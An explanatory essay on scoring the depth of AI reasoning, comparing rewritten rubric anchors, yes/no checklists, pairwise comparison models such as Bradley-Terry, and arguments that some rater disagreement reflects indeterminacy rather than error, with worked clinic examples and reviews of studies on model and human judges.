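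Ruth and Omar now both give the original clinic answer a 2, because its four linked steps are reasons but none of them mentions a rival explanation. A second answer might add that the clinic began to charge for missed appointments in April, but that patients exempt from the charge improved just as much. That answer earns a 4, because it tests the rival explanation against a fact. An answer that only mentions the charge earns a 3. The benchmarks would again pair a short answer that scores 5 with a long one that scores 2.

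### Whether the ambiguity has only moved

Critics reply that the new wording is still ambiguous. Replacing "deep" with "thorough" doesn't help, and even the new clinic anchors depend on "specific" and "test". If an answer says that patients may have been more careful that spring, Ruth might count this as a specific rival cause, while Omar might say that it only redescribes the drop. An answer could also earn a 3 by naming an absurd cause. If the rubric's author adds the word "plausible" to prevent this, Ruth and Omar can disagree about what is plausible.

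The anchor school's best answer is that some ambiguities affect far fewer scores than others. The old wording could divide Ruth and Omar on any answer whose length and treatment of rival causes pointed to different scores, while the new wording divides them only when an answer contains a doubtful rival. If that happens in 6 answers out of 100 instead of 30, the rewrite has prevented most of these disagreements, though not all. The rubric's author can then rule on the doubtful cases and add them to the benchmarks, as Tseng and colleagues did with questions containing "explain". A team can test whether this works by scoring the same answers under both versions and checking whether the response-by-scorer interaction shrinks.

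Each new ruling makes the rubric longer, though, and human scorers have to remember it. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* quotes a few descriptors from a common rubric for second-language essays and notes that they make up only 5% of those a rater must know. A model judge can reread a long list of rulings for every answer, which makes this approach more practical for models than it was for people. It can't look up a case that the author never thought of, so there will always be some judgement left. (Some critics go further and argue that no wording could ever be enough.)

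The other objection is that the new anchors adopt Omar's view of depth without arguing for it over Ruth's, which was that depth meant a sustained chain of reasoning. The problem becomes obvious outside the clinic, where these anchors would give a correct twenty-step mathematical proof a 2 because it names no rival causes.

Defenders can reply that every standard involves a decision, and that a public decision is better than each scorer's private one. The manager has good reason to care about rival causes, because otherwise she might spend money on reminders that don't work. A team scoring proofs can write different anchors, which fits Jonsson and Svingby's finding that topic-specific rubrics are more reliable. The team can also rename the clinic dimension from "depth" to "testing of rival causes", and score the chain of reasoning separately so that Ruth's view still counts.

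That reply works for the manager, who has one question to answer. It helps a developer less if they want to say that one model reasons more deeply than another across medicine, mathematics and law. Separate anchors for each subject may give the developer reliable scores for several narrower skills, but the developer would still need evidence that those skills are related enough to combine into a single score for depth.

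## The case for replacing graded scales

Even with good anchors, a scorer has to decide which of five levels best fits an answer. Some critics would drop the levels, arguing that "How deep is this reasoning, from 1 to 5?" requires scorers to judge both what an answer contains and how much that is worth, and that scorers who see the same things in an answer still weigh them differently. One proposal is to ask scorers only whether an answer meets each of several yes/no criteria, then use a formula to add up the results. The other is to show scorers two answers and ask which is better.

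### Splitting depth into yes/no criteria

Suppose a team scores answers to the clinic question with four criteria instead of the depth scale. Ruth and Omar apply the criteria to the original answer, which has four linked steps, and to a short reply: "The new charge may explain the drop. Check whether patients exempt from it also missed fewer appointments."

| Criterion | Original answer | Short reply |
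|---|---|---|
| Links at least three steps from the evidence to a conclusion | 1 | 0 |
| Names a rival explanation | 0 | 1 |
| Says what evidence would decide between the explanations | 0 | 1 |
| Says how certain the conclusion is | 0 | 0 |

Ruth and Omar were two levels apart on the original answer on the old scale, but they can now agree on all eight marks. With equal weights, the original answer scores 0.25 and the short reply 0.50. If the team thinks a sustained argument matters most and gives the top criterion a weight of 3, the ranking reverses even though the marks stay the same. The original answer then scores 3/6 = 0.50 and the short reply 2/6 = 0.33.

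Criteria can also carry penalties. Rao and Callison-Burch give undesirable features negative weights and divide by the positive weights alone:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. A total below 0 counts as 0. If the team adds "invents a fact about the clinic" with a weight of −1, and the short reply turns out to have invented the charge, its score under equal weights drops from 2/4 to 1/4.

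The main advantage of replacing a graded scale with specific criteria is that anyone can trace the total back to particular marks. A developer who sees a 0 on "names a rival explanation" knows what the reasoning lacked, which a 2 for depth wouldn't show. When two scorers disagree, the team can also see which criterion they marked differently.

### Agreement between model judges on checklists

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this idea for model judges. The researchers broke dimensions such as coherence and relevance into narrower parts and wrote a few yes-or-no questions for each. GPT-4o then added variations and filtered out poor or repetitive questions, which increased the number of questions about a summary's relevance from five to 26. A response's score is the share of questions answered "yes". Twelve models, all now superseded, scored the same summaries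 and chatbot replies with both these checklists and G-Eval, a widely used method in which the judge gives a graded score.

Lee and colleagues report that checklists raised agreement between the judges by 0.45 on average. They report Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss's kappa, which both correct for chance, so Jiang and colleagues seem to be mistaken in objecting that the figure is raw agreement.

The size of the gain is less certain. The 0.45 matches the average rise in alpha over G-Eval across six groupings of the models and two datasets, but the average rise in kappa is only 0.23. With complete yes/no data the two coefficients should be nearly equal, yet when Lee and colleagues converted G-Eval's grades for chatbot replies to two levels, the three largest models had an alpha of 0.01 and a kappa of 0.57. A gap that wide probably comes from the calculation rather than the judges, so the smaller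 gain is safer to rely on.

Part of the gain comes from having fewer levels. On the summaries, kappa for all twelve models was 0.19 with graded scores, 0.28 after the researchers converted those grades to two levels, and 0.48 with checklists. For the three largest models, the figures were 0.16, 0.46 and 0.67, so merging the levels accounted for more than half of their improvement. Lee and colleagues reasonably conclude that the format of the scores doesn't explain the whole difference.

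There is another way for a long checklist to produce high agreement. Imagine two scorers who say "yes" to an easy question for 90% of answers and to a hard question for 10%, but whose marks on any given answer are otherwise unrelated. They agree 82% of the time on each question, exactly as often as chance predicts, so kappa is 0 for both. If a researcher pools the two questions, half of all the marks are "yes", chance agreement drops to 50%, and kappa becomes

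$$\frac{0.82 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.64$$

The scorers have agreed only that one question is easier than the other. The averages in *CheckEval* don't show how much of the judges' agreement is of this kind. A team that wants to know whether its scorers recognise deep answers should calculate agreement separately for each criterion.

The checklists brought the models' ratings somewhat closer to human ratings. The average rank correlation between the two rose from 0.40 to 0.48 for summaries and from 0.43 to 0.56 for chatbot replies. Weaker judges gained most. GPT-4o rose from 0.32 to 0.50 on the summaries, while Mistral Large, already the best judge, rose from 0.52 to 0.55.

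It is less clear that checklists help people agree with each other. When three annotators applied the relevance checklist to 100 summaries, their kappa was 0.53. Lee and colleagues put agreement among the people who originally graded those summaries at about 0.7. The two groups worked under different conditions, so this doesn't show that checklists made agreement worse, but it doesn't support using them either. The study also had no dimension for reasoning. Reasoning traces are often long, and the researchers expect yes/no answers to work less well for long texts, where the first half may be coherent and the second half muddled.

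### Physicians and the HealthBench criteria

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle conversations about health, scores responses against criteria written by physicians, each worth between −10 and +10 points. To check how consistently physicians apply these criteria, OpenAI took 34 of them and had physicians mark whether a response met a given criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 marks from 186 physicians. The marks cover 29,511 pairings of one response with one criterion, nearly all marked by exactly two physicians.

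The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, which is weaker agreement than it sounds. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore a little under 0.4, calculated roughly from these totals.

Differences in how readily physicians said "met" accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in marks, which supports the idea that yes/no criteria leave less room for strict and lenient scorers. Which criterion the physicians were applying accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to particular cases. This remainder includes real differences between responses that met a criterion and responses that didn't, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the response, although they treat all of it as noise in the physicians' judgments. Judging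 by how often pairs of physicians disagreed, about three-fifths of the total variance comes from physicians marking the same case differently. No physician marked a case twice, so the data can't separate random error from settled differences of opinion.

Rewording the worst criteria would probably not have reduced disagreement much, because differences between criteria explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. However, these were all "consensus" criteria, and a team's first draft might contain much worse ones.

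Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where it had no such problem. Where the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same rate. If the clinic had started charging for missed appointments, the team should tell its scorers, who would otherwise have to guess whether an answer's rival explanation is real. Even so, missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

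A criterion can also be hard to apply when an answer satisfies it only by implication. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that uses yes/no criteria, found substantial but uneven agreement between two groups of physicians. Some of the difficult responses were broadly plausible but left important points unstated, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. In the clinic example, an answer might say that patients who were exempt from the charge also improved, without calling the charge a rival explanation. The default instructions for model judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit allow a response to meet a criterion implicitly. A team that requires an explicit statement would get different scores from the same criteria.

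### Criteria that leave the threshold open

Many yes-or-no criteria still require scorers to judge how much of something is enough. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Gemini 3 Flash with human graders on 27 criteria for university students' chemistry answers. Agreement was high for specific facts, with a kappa of 0.87 for whether a student said that two electrons experience the same core charge. Kappa was −0.39, much worse than chance, for whether a student "partially explains" how potential energy relates to ionisation energy. Gemini tended to give credit for partial explanations that the graders had rejected.

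That criterion was paired with another, "correctly explains", worth two points instead of one, so together they formed a three-level scale. Perhaps the judge also reasoned that a student who explains something fully has explained it partially, and ticked both criteria where the graders ticked only one. The figures are uncertain because there were only 32 answers per criterion, but the kappa of 0.59 for the whole set did not reveal that the judge's marks on one criterion tended to be the opposite of the graders'.

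The same researchers' test on research reports is more relevant to reasoning depth. The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored reports from three AI research systems, producing 2,793 pairs of judgments. They agreed on 78.5% of the pairs (kappa = 0.53). They disagreed 14.3% of the time on criteria worded around depth, about half as often as on criteria about critical analysis.

This is weak evidence that yes/no criteria make depth easy to score, because only 84 judgments fell in the depth group. About 12 were disagreements, so the 95% interval for the disagreement rate would be roughly 8 to 23% even if all 84 were independent. They probably weren't, since the judges applied each criterion to three systems, which would make 28 criteria. The criteria were grouped by keyword, and a criterion could belong to more than one group. Keywords can't separate criteria that require plenty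 of detail from criteria that require a sustained argument, which is the distinction Ruth and Omar disagree about.

Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) provide more direct counter-evidence in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*. They studied 631 German-language answers to tasks in critical online reasoning, in which economics and medical students gather information on the web and argue from it. Scorers applied different thresholds to yes/no criteria, though total scores were steadier.

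Suppose Ruth and Omar mark an answer on ten criteria. Only Ruth accepts "other things changed that spring" as a rival explanation, and only Omar accepts "probably" as a statement of certainty. If each gives two marks that the other withholds, both can score the answer 6 out of 10 while disagreeing on four of the ten criteria. The total is good enough for ranking answers, but a developer who wants to know which skill a model lacks would get a different diagnosis from each scorer.

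Totals differ when one scorer consistently has a lower threshold for crediting criteria, because the differences add up. In the test on research reports, Gemini 3 Flash credited OpenAI's system with a weighted 77% of the criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 62%. The two judges still ranked the three systems in the same order, but a developer who required a score of 70% would accept OpenAI's system if Gemini scored it and reject it if Claude did. Graded scales have the same problem when scorers differ in severity.

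Yes/no criteria may still be easier to apply than finer ones. Baumartz and colleagues cite research by Deng and others in which models' scores matched people's less well when criteria had more than two levels. They also cite a comparison of four models with university graders, in which agreement was higher on criteria about facts and definitions than on those that required inference. Replacing a judgment of depth with a list of facts to check about an answer should therefore improve agreement, though this is less likely if each item still requires an inference.

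### Who chooses the criteria and their weights

Once a team has a list, whoever wrote it, rather than the scorers, settles much of the argument about depth. Ruth would include linked steps, Omar would include rival explanations, and the weights determine which counts more toward the score. A scorer who follows the rubric faithfully can no longer apply their own view of depth.

Models can help write criteria, but they need supervision. When Lee and colleagues let models divide up the dimensions, the models often strayed from the definitions, for example by mixing coherence with fluency. The researchers then required people to choose the divisions.

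The weights could come from data. Lee and colleagues used a fifth of the human-rated summaries to estimate how much each question should count, then tested the weighted scores on the twelve models. Rank correlation with human ratings improved for only two models, so the researchers kept equal weights. By contrast, *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that learning how to combine the answers improved both agreement between judges and accuracy against human judgments. Weights learned from human ratings reflect the raters' priorities. If most raters interpret depth as Ruth does, the weights will favour long chains of reasoning.

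A team can also infer weights from choices, which may be easier for the clinic manager than assigning numbers. Call the weights in the clinic table $w_1$ to $w_4$, from top to bottom. If the manager prefers the short reply to the original answer, then

$$w_2 + w_3 > w_1$$

Each further choice rules out more combinations. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests this procedure on 80 evaluators, with at most four comparisons each. For 78 of them, at least one set of weights fitted all their choices.

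That is encouraging, but the test is easy to pass. The evaluators made 180 comparisons, about two each, and many different weights will fit two choices. The manager's preference fits equal weights, but it also fits $w_1 = 1.9$ with the other weights at 1, which would nearly tie the two answers. No positive weights fit the other two evaluators' choices. Those evaluators may have been inconsistent, or they may have cared about something that a weighted sum can't express.

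### What a sum leaves out

When a rubric adds up points, success on one criterion makes up for failure on another. Suppose a medical rubric has ten minor criteria worth 1 point each and a critical one worth 5, such as telling a patient with chest pain to seek emergency care. A response that meets all the minor criteria but misses the critical one scores 10/15, or 0.67, which may look respectable beside other models' scores.

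A 2026 study by Ismail and others, described by Jiang and colleagues, supports this worry. Clinicians wrote 184 weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios. Models met 80 to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32 to 42% of the critical ones, and more than half of the critical criteria weren't met by any model. Jiang and colleagues recommend capping the score of any response that misses a safety-critical item, however well it does otherwise. The clinic team could likewise cap depth at 0.4 for any answer that names no rival explanation, and so stop relying on a sum for what it cares about most.

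An answer can also contain the parts of an argument without connecting them. For example, it might name a seasonal dip as the rival explanation, then propose to check patients who were exempt from the charge. A literal scorer would give it one mark for naming a rival and another for proposing evidence, even though the evidence has nothing to do with the rival. The team can fix this by requiring the evidence to be about the rival the answer named. But as more criteria depend on how parts of the answer relate, the scorer is again judging the whole argument.

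A checklist also gives no credit for good reasoning that its author didn't foresee, and a response can cover every item without being right. Both weaknesses matter more when developers use the score in training. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small language model with rubric scores as its reward, on tasks with four to nine yes/no criteria. Its average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 on the prompts they used to choose the best version. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. When the reward is a sum, criteria of the same weight add the same amount, so training will tend to improve whichever are easier.

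### Choosing the better of two answers

Comparing answers avoids both the list and the scale. Ruth and Omar see two answers to the clinic question and choose the one with deeper reasoning. Neither has to decide what a score of 3 means, and a strict scorer can't mark both answers down, because they have to choose one.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out in 1927 how to turn such choices into measurements. He assumed that a judge's impression of the same thing varies a little from one occasion to the next. A weaker answer will therefore sometimes beat a slightly stronger one, but almost never a much stronger one, so the share of comparisons an answer wins indicates how far ahead it is. If the variations follow a bell curve, as Thurstone assumed, an answer that wins 69% of the time is ahead by half a standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, and one that wins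 84% is ahead by a full standard deviation.

Most researchers now use the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which has the same logic and simpler arithmetic. It gives each answer a score $\theta$, and the probability that answer $A$ beats answer $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

The difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that scorers prefer one to the other. Suppose that in 15 of 20 comparisons, scorers prefer an answer that tests the new charge to one that only mentions it. The odds are 3 to 1, so the difference is ln 3 = 1.10. In 12 of 20 comparisons, they prefer the answer that only mentions the charge to the original answer, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the difference is 0.41. If the original answer scores 0, the answer that mentions the charge scores 0.41 and the one that tests it scores 1.50.

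The model can now predict the result of a comparison that nobody has made. Multiplying the odds shows that the answer that tests the charge should beat the original at odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time. Scorers therefore don't need to see every pair. A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs, but a computer can estimate all the scores from a fraction of them as long as chains of comparisons connect the answers.

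However, comparing answers doesn't settle what depth means. If Ruth and Omar compare a long answer that considers no rival causes with a short one that considers several, Ruth will choose the long one every time and Omar the short one. With equal numbers of each kind of scorer, each answer wins half the comparisons, and the model gives them the same score, as it would if everyone had found them hard to tell apart. Scorers who compare pairs of stories often disagree too, so the problem isn't limited to numerical scales.

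A choice also carries less information than a set of marks. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that yes/no marks on two responses imply which one better meets the rubric, but a preference doesn't reveal which criteria either response met. A developer who wants to improve a model's reasoning needs to know whether an answer won because its conclusion was right or because its reasoning was better.

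### How reliable comparative judgement is

Schools and exam boards have tried this method, which they call comparative judgement, as an alternative to marking. Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, championed it and reported reliabilities above 0.9, higher than essay markers usually achieve. Daisy Christodoulou and Chris Wheadon, whose company No More Marking runs comparative judgement for schools, argued for AI judges in a 2026 report. Baumartz and colleagues also describe an experiment by Shibata and Miyamura, who had models choose between pairs of essays and converted the results to rubric scores. On two sets of essays, this outperformed other ways of prompting the models in most cases.

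How often judges agree on comparisons depends on how closely matched the answers are. Suppose two judges choose independently and both follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the answers are 3 units apart on the model's scale, each judge picks the better one 95% of the time, and the two agree on 91% of pairs. If the answers are half a unit apart, they agree on only 53%. An AI judge could therefore look excellent on random pairs from a set of mixed quality and poor on pairs from near the top of that set.

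The reliability figures for schools may be too high, because Tom Bramley, of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, used simulations to argue that the adaptive pairing in Pollitt's version inflates the reliability coefficient. In adaptive pairing, after a few rounds, a computer pairs essays whose estimated scores are close. This seems efficient, since a comparison between equals gives more than five times as much statistical information as one between essays 3 units apart.

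For example, if eight essays are equally good, four will still win in the first round by luck. If the computer then pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers, the only comparisons between the two groups are the four from the first round, all won by the same group. The model therefore estimates a large difference in quality, which later rounds never correct. Real systems are less extreme, but early luck can persist in the same way.

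The usual coefficient compares the spread of the estimated scores with their estimated error:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{S^2 - E^2}{S^2}$$

where $S^2$ is the variance of the estimated scores and $E^2$ is the average squared error. Suppose the essays' real variance is 1 and the error variance is also 1. The estimates should have a variance of 2, and reliability should be 0.50. If adaptive pairing stretches their variance to 4 while the calculated error stays at 1, reported reliability rises to 0.75, although the judges are no better at telling the essays apart.

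Bramley's criticism applies to adaptive pairing, not to comparison in general. A team can instead pair answers at random, though it will need more comparisons. It can also have two separate groups of judges compare the same answers and then correlate their scores, since chance results in one group's early comparisons are unlikely to recur in the other's. Neither method would reveal a preference that all the judges share, such as one for longer answers.

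### Putting comparisons on a common scale

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. If the three clinic answers scored 10, 10.41 and 11.50, every prediction would stay the same, so the scores can't show whether the best answer is any good. A developer also can't use them to compare the best answer to the clinic question with the best answer to a law question, unless someone has compared answers across the two questions.

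*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* combines comparisons with yes/no criteria to solve this. The researchers worked on search results, not on reasoning. A model judge repeatedly scored documents in groups of ten, and the researchers kept only the differences between scores, which they used to fit a Bradley-Terry model for each search query. The judge then checked every document against the same five criteria, from whether its topic is related to the query up to whether it treats the topic "in depth rather than superficially". The method links the two kinds of judgment with a formula:

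$$P(\text{document meets criterion } c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_c(\tau\theta + \alpha - \beta_c)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the document's Bradley-Terry score. For each query, $\alpha$ shifts the scores up or down and $\tau$ stretches or compresses them. $\beta_c$ is the difficulty of criterion $c$, and $\gamma_c$ is how sharply that criterion separates better documents from worse ones. The criteria are the same for every query, so they work like questions that appear on several versions of an exam.

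Suppose the best answers to a clinic question and a law question both have Bradley-Terry scores of 1. Most clinic answers fail even the easy criteria, so $\alpha$ is −2 for that question. The law answers do well, so $\alpha$ is 1 for theirs. With $\tau$ at 1, the adjusted scores are −1 and 2. For a criterion with a difficulty of 0 and a $\gamma_c$ of 1, the clinic answer has a 27% chance of meeting it and the law answer 88%. Their Bradley-Terry scores were equal only because the two answers were compared with different sets of answers.

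The adjustment raised the correlation across queries between the documents' average score and the average grade from human annotators from 0.538 to 0.795. The method was also fairly robust to changes in how the researchers wrote the criteria. They tried fifteen other versions on one benchmark, and clear differences between search systems reversed only when a version ignored the query or made all the criteria very easy or very hard.

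But the criteria never change the order of documents within a query, which comes entirely from the comparisons. If the judge prefers longer documents, those documents will still score higher after the adjustment. Ruth's and Omar's rankings for the clinic question would differ as much as before.

Depth was also the weakest of the five criteria at separating documents, with a $\gamma_c$ of 0.69, compared with 0.94 to 1.17 for the others. As a document goes from half a unit below a criterion's difficulty to half a unit above it, its chance of passing rises from 41% to 59% for depth, but from 36% to 64% for topical relevance. Depth was also by far the hardest criterion to meet, so few documents were near its threshold, which may have made the estimate of its $\gamma_c$ less certain. To place reasoning on a common scale, a team would need several depth criteria at different levels of difficulty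 and, as with any rubric, would have to decide what each should require.

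## The case that some disagreement is not error

Someone has to decide what depth requires, whether a team rewrites its anchors, splits depth into yes/no criteria or compares answers in pairs. Some researchers doubt that there is always one right decision. Ruth and Omar may both know the subject, read the clinic answer carefully and follow the rubric, and still give it a 4 and a 2, because the rubric allows both readings or because they value different qualities. If so, the team can learn something about the rubric from their disagreement, and would lose that information by training Ruth and Omar to agree.

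The claim that some disagreement is not error is easy to abuse, since anyone with careless scorers can call their disagreement subjectivity. Defending it requires an argument that competent scorers can differ, and a way to tell their differences from mistakes.

### What preset criteria leave out

The argument comes from university marking. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that when teachers grade essays, designs and other open-ended student work against criteria fixed in advance, the system's criteria and rules alone can't produce a fully valid grade for every piece of work. He calls this indeterminacy and distinguishes it from ambiguity, which more information can clear up. Indeterminacy lasts until someone changes the grading system or the problem.

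One reason is that any list of criteria is only a sample of those that could apply. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler collected more than 50 from existing lists and could have found more. Some work will therefore have merits that a rubric doesn't cover. Suppose an answer to the clinic question points out that the clinic began recording late cancellations separately in April, so missed appointments may not have dropped at all. That may be the most useful thing anyone could tell the manager. But under the new anchors, an answer earns credit for testing a rival cause of the drop, and this one questions whether there was a drop. One scorer might interpret "rival cause" loosely and give the answer a 4, while another might keep to the wording and give it a 2.

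Sadler describes teachers who face the same problem when they notice a crucial quality that isn't on their list of criteria. If they count it, they break an implicit promise to students that only the listed criteria matter. A team scoring an AI model has made no such promise, so it can add the criterion, but then it has to rescore the earlier answers.

Scorers can also disagree because of how criteria are worded. The meaning of terms such as "coherence" and "originality" depends partly on context, so two teachers can read the same criterion differently while marking the same assignment. Longer definitions have the same problem, and leave the kind of doubt that "specific" left in the new clinic anchors. Sadler adds that assessors may recognise some qualities from experience without being able to put them into words.

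Two scorers can agree about everything in an answer and still grade it differently because they weight the criteria differently. Sadler calls the choice of weights discretionary. Teachers choose them with care, but no accepted principle or body of evidence favors one set. Researchers can check a formula for predicting disease against a later scan, but there is no independent measure of an essay's true grade to check the weights against. A weighted sum also leaves out how criteria interact. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and the quality of some work depends on how two qualities combine.

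Sadler's reasoning is stronger than his evidence. He refined his observations in conversations with academics and gives no counts of how often the problem arises. He proposes that a set of criteria is adequate if nobody can find outstanding work that falls short on some of them, or mediocre work that does well on all of them. A team could test this by asking experts for an overall verdict on each answer before they see the rubric, then looking for mismatches between the verdicts and the rubric scores.

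He also doesn't claim that Ruth and Omar are both right. He assumes that each piece of work has a "true" appraisal and argues that a well-managed overall judgement may come closer to it than a sum of separate scores. He concedes that fatigue, order effects and drift have long been documented in overall judgements. He exempts work whose quality a few measurable criteria fully capture, such as a technical solution that has to be effective, efficient and robust. Much AI output is of this kind, but an argument about why patients started turning up is not.

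### Letting scorers mark every acceptable score

Researchers who collect human labels for training language systems reached a similar position. They had usually asked several people to label each example and kept the majority's choice. In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty disputed the assumption behind this practice, that each example has one correct label. Barbara Plank's 2022 work on human label variation is part of what later researchers call a "perspectivist turn", in which researchers treat disagreement as information to keep during training and evaluation.

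Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, apply this idea to model judges. They start by observing that a single person may find several scores reasonable for the same response. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, gives two causes of this indeterminacy. An instruction can be ambiguous because it lacks context, as when the clinic's question leaves out whether the manager is about to renew the contract for the reminders. It can also be vague because it relies on a poorly defined concept, and "depth" is a fair example.

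Most studies force scorers to choose one score anyway. Guerdan and colleagues would have them mark every score they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. To see why this could change which model judge looks best, suppose many people and two judges, each run many times, decide whether the clinic answer is deep:

| | Accept only "deep" | Accept only "not deep" | Accept either | Choose "deep" when forced | Accept "deep" at all |
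|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Judge A | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Judge B | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

People who would accept either verdict all say "not deep" when forced to choose, perhaps out of caution, while Judge B says "deep" in the same position. Judge A therefore matches people's forced choices exactly, and Judge B looks poor. But Judge B has the same view of the answer as the people do, and Judge A misses that half of them would accept "deep". Guerdan and colleagues measure this with the squared difference between the shares that accept each verdict. It is 0 for Judge B. For Judge A it is

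$$(0.2 - 0.5)^2 + (0.8 - 0.8)^2 = 0.09$$

The difference matters to a developer who wants to find every answer that at least 40% of people would accept as deep, because Judge B would include this answer and Judge A would leave it out.

Nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices. The choices split evenly if half of a group accepts only "deep" and the other half only "not deep", but also if everyone would accept either verdict and tosses a coin. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only when the task tells scorers what to do when in doubt, such as choosing "maybe" whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

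Guerdan and colleagues then compared eight commercial models, all now superseded, as judges on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices and Mistral Small came seventh. When the comparison allowed for every acceptable rating, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to block were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. In the published version, they compared nine judges, and the largest shortfall from relying on forced choices was 31%.

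These results depend on an assumption about people. The judges answered in both formats, ten times per item, but the human data contained only forced choices. The researchers therefore had to model the human response sets, using a single number for each task:

$$\beta = P(\text{would also accept the positive rating} \mid \text{chose the negative one})$$

In the clinic example, 80 of every 100 people say "not deep" when forced to choose, and 30 of those 80 would also have accepted "deep", so $\beta$ is 0.375. Guerdan and colleagues couldn't measure $\beta$ for people, so they tried values across the range they had measured in the judges, which was 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. They also assumed $\beta$ was the same for every item in a task, which is probably not quite true, since some answers are much more doubtful than others.

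The finding depends on how often people see more than one acceptable rating. When they rarely do, the old method works fairly well. Its best version chose judges nearly as good as the new method's until $\beta$ reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Reasoning depth wasn't among the tasks, and a team that wants to know its own $\beta$ would have to ask its scorers. It may not have to ask about many items, since 100 items rated in both formats gave results almost as good as complete information in the experiments.

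Guerdan and colleagues also support clear rubrics. Their first recommendation is to specify the task fully wherever possible, which advocates of better anchors would endorse. They propose response sets for the doubt that remains after that.

### Seven readers and 60 pairs of stories

Agreement was low in a study of fiction, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written them. In each pair, one story came from a "reasoning" model, trained to deliberate before answering, and the other from a model without that training. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and 20 compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Readers chose the better story on each of five qualities (authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional force and narrative complexity) and then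 the one they preferred overall, with no ties allowed.

The study measures the psychological depth of stories written by reasoning models. Its readers didn't judge any arguments, so it doesn't show how much people agree about the depth of reasoning.

Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.070 over the six questions. Pairs of readers made the same choice 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was highest for empathy, with an alpha of 0.186, and lowest for narrative complexity, at 0.018. For six of the seven readers, though, choices on at least one dimension tracked their own overall preference, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. The researchers conclude that the readers disagreed mostly because they weighed the dimensions differently.

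*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models? Depends on Who's Judging* is a shorter, earlier report of the same study, from September 2026. It has the same 60 pairs, seven readers and alpha, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Its explanation of the low agreement is more cautious than the later paper's. It lists readers' tastes, noise, and a rubric that can't separate stories of similar quality as possible causes.

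The two papers also give different impressions of how far agreement fell. The September paper reports an alpha of about 0.72 from the rubric's first test, which other researchers ran on stories of much more varied quality. For that same test, the November paper reports a single-reader reliability of 0.24, compared with 0.08 for the new pairs. If 0.24 is the better figure, readers never agreed much about individual stories, and using closely matched pairs reduced agreement further.

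The researchers also had a panel of model judges score every story. On the earlier stories, the panel's scores had a rank correlation of 0.644 with the average human ratings. On the new pairs, the panel preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 cases (98.3%), while readers gave the reasoning model's stories 55.2% of their votes.

Those two percentages aren't quite comparable. Suppose six readers in ten prefer GPT-5's story in every pair. A judge that always sided with the majority would choose GPT-5 100% of the time, although readers gave it only 60% of their votes. A gap of that kind would show that a single verdict hides a minority, not that the judge is wrong. The DeepSeek pairs are better evidence of a real mismatch. Readers leaned the other way, giving R1 only 42.9% of their votes, and the panel still chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. It matched the readers' majority in just 30% of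 them. (Model judges have other faults, but this one is easy to miss, because all five versions of the judge agreed with one another.)

### Five experts and a target

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* reports disagreement about technical work. Five researchers in AI for chemistry scored 30 outputs from an assistant that plans syntheses and designs molecules. On one dimension, scope adherence, they rated whether the assistant had stayed within its intended scope and used its capabilities appropriately, choosing "Below Target", "On Target" or "Above Target". One scorer rated only one output "Below Target", while another gave 13 outputs that rating.

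Those two must have disagreed about at least 12 of the 30 outputs. Occasional lapses are unlikely to produce such a gap, and the researchers attribute it to different interpretations of the rubric. But the counts alone are equally consistent with one scorer being stricter than the other. To tell which explanation is right, the researchers would need to know which outputs each scorer marked down and why.

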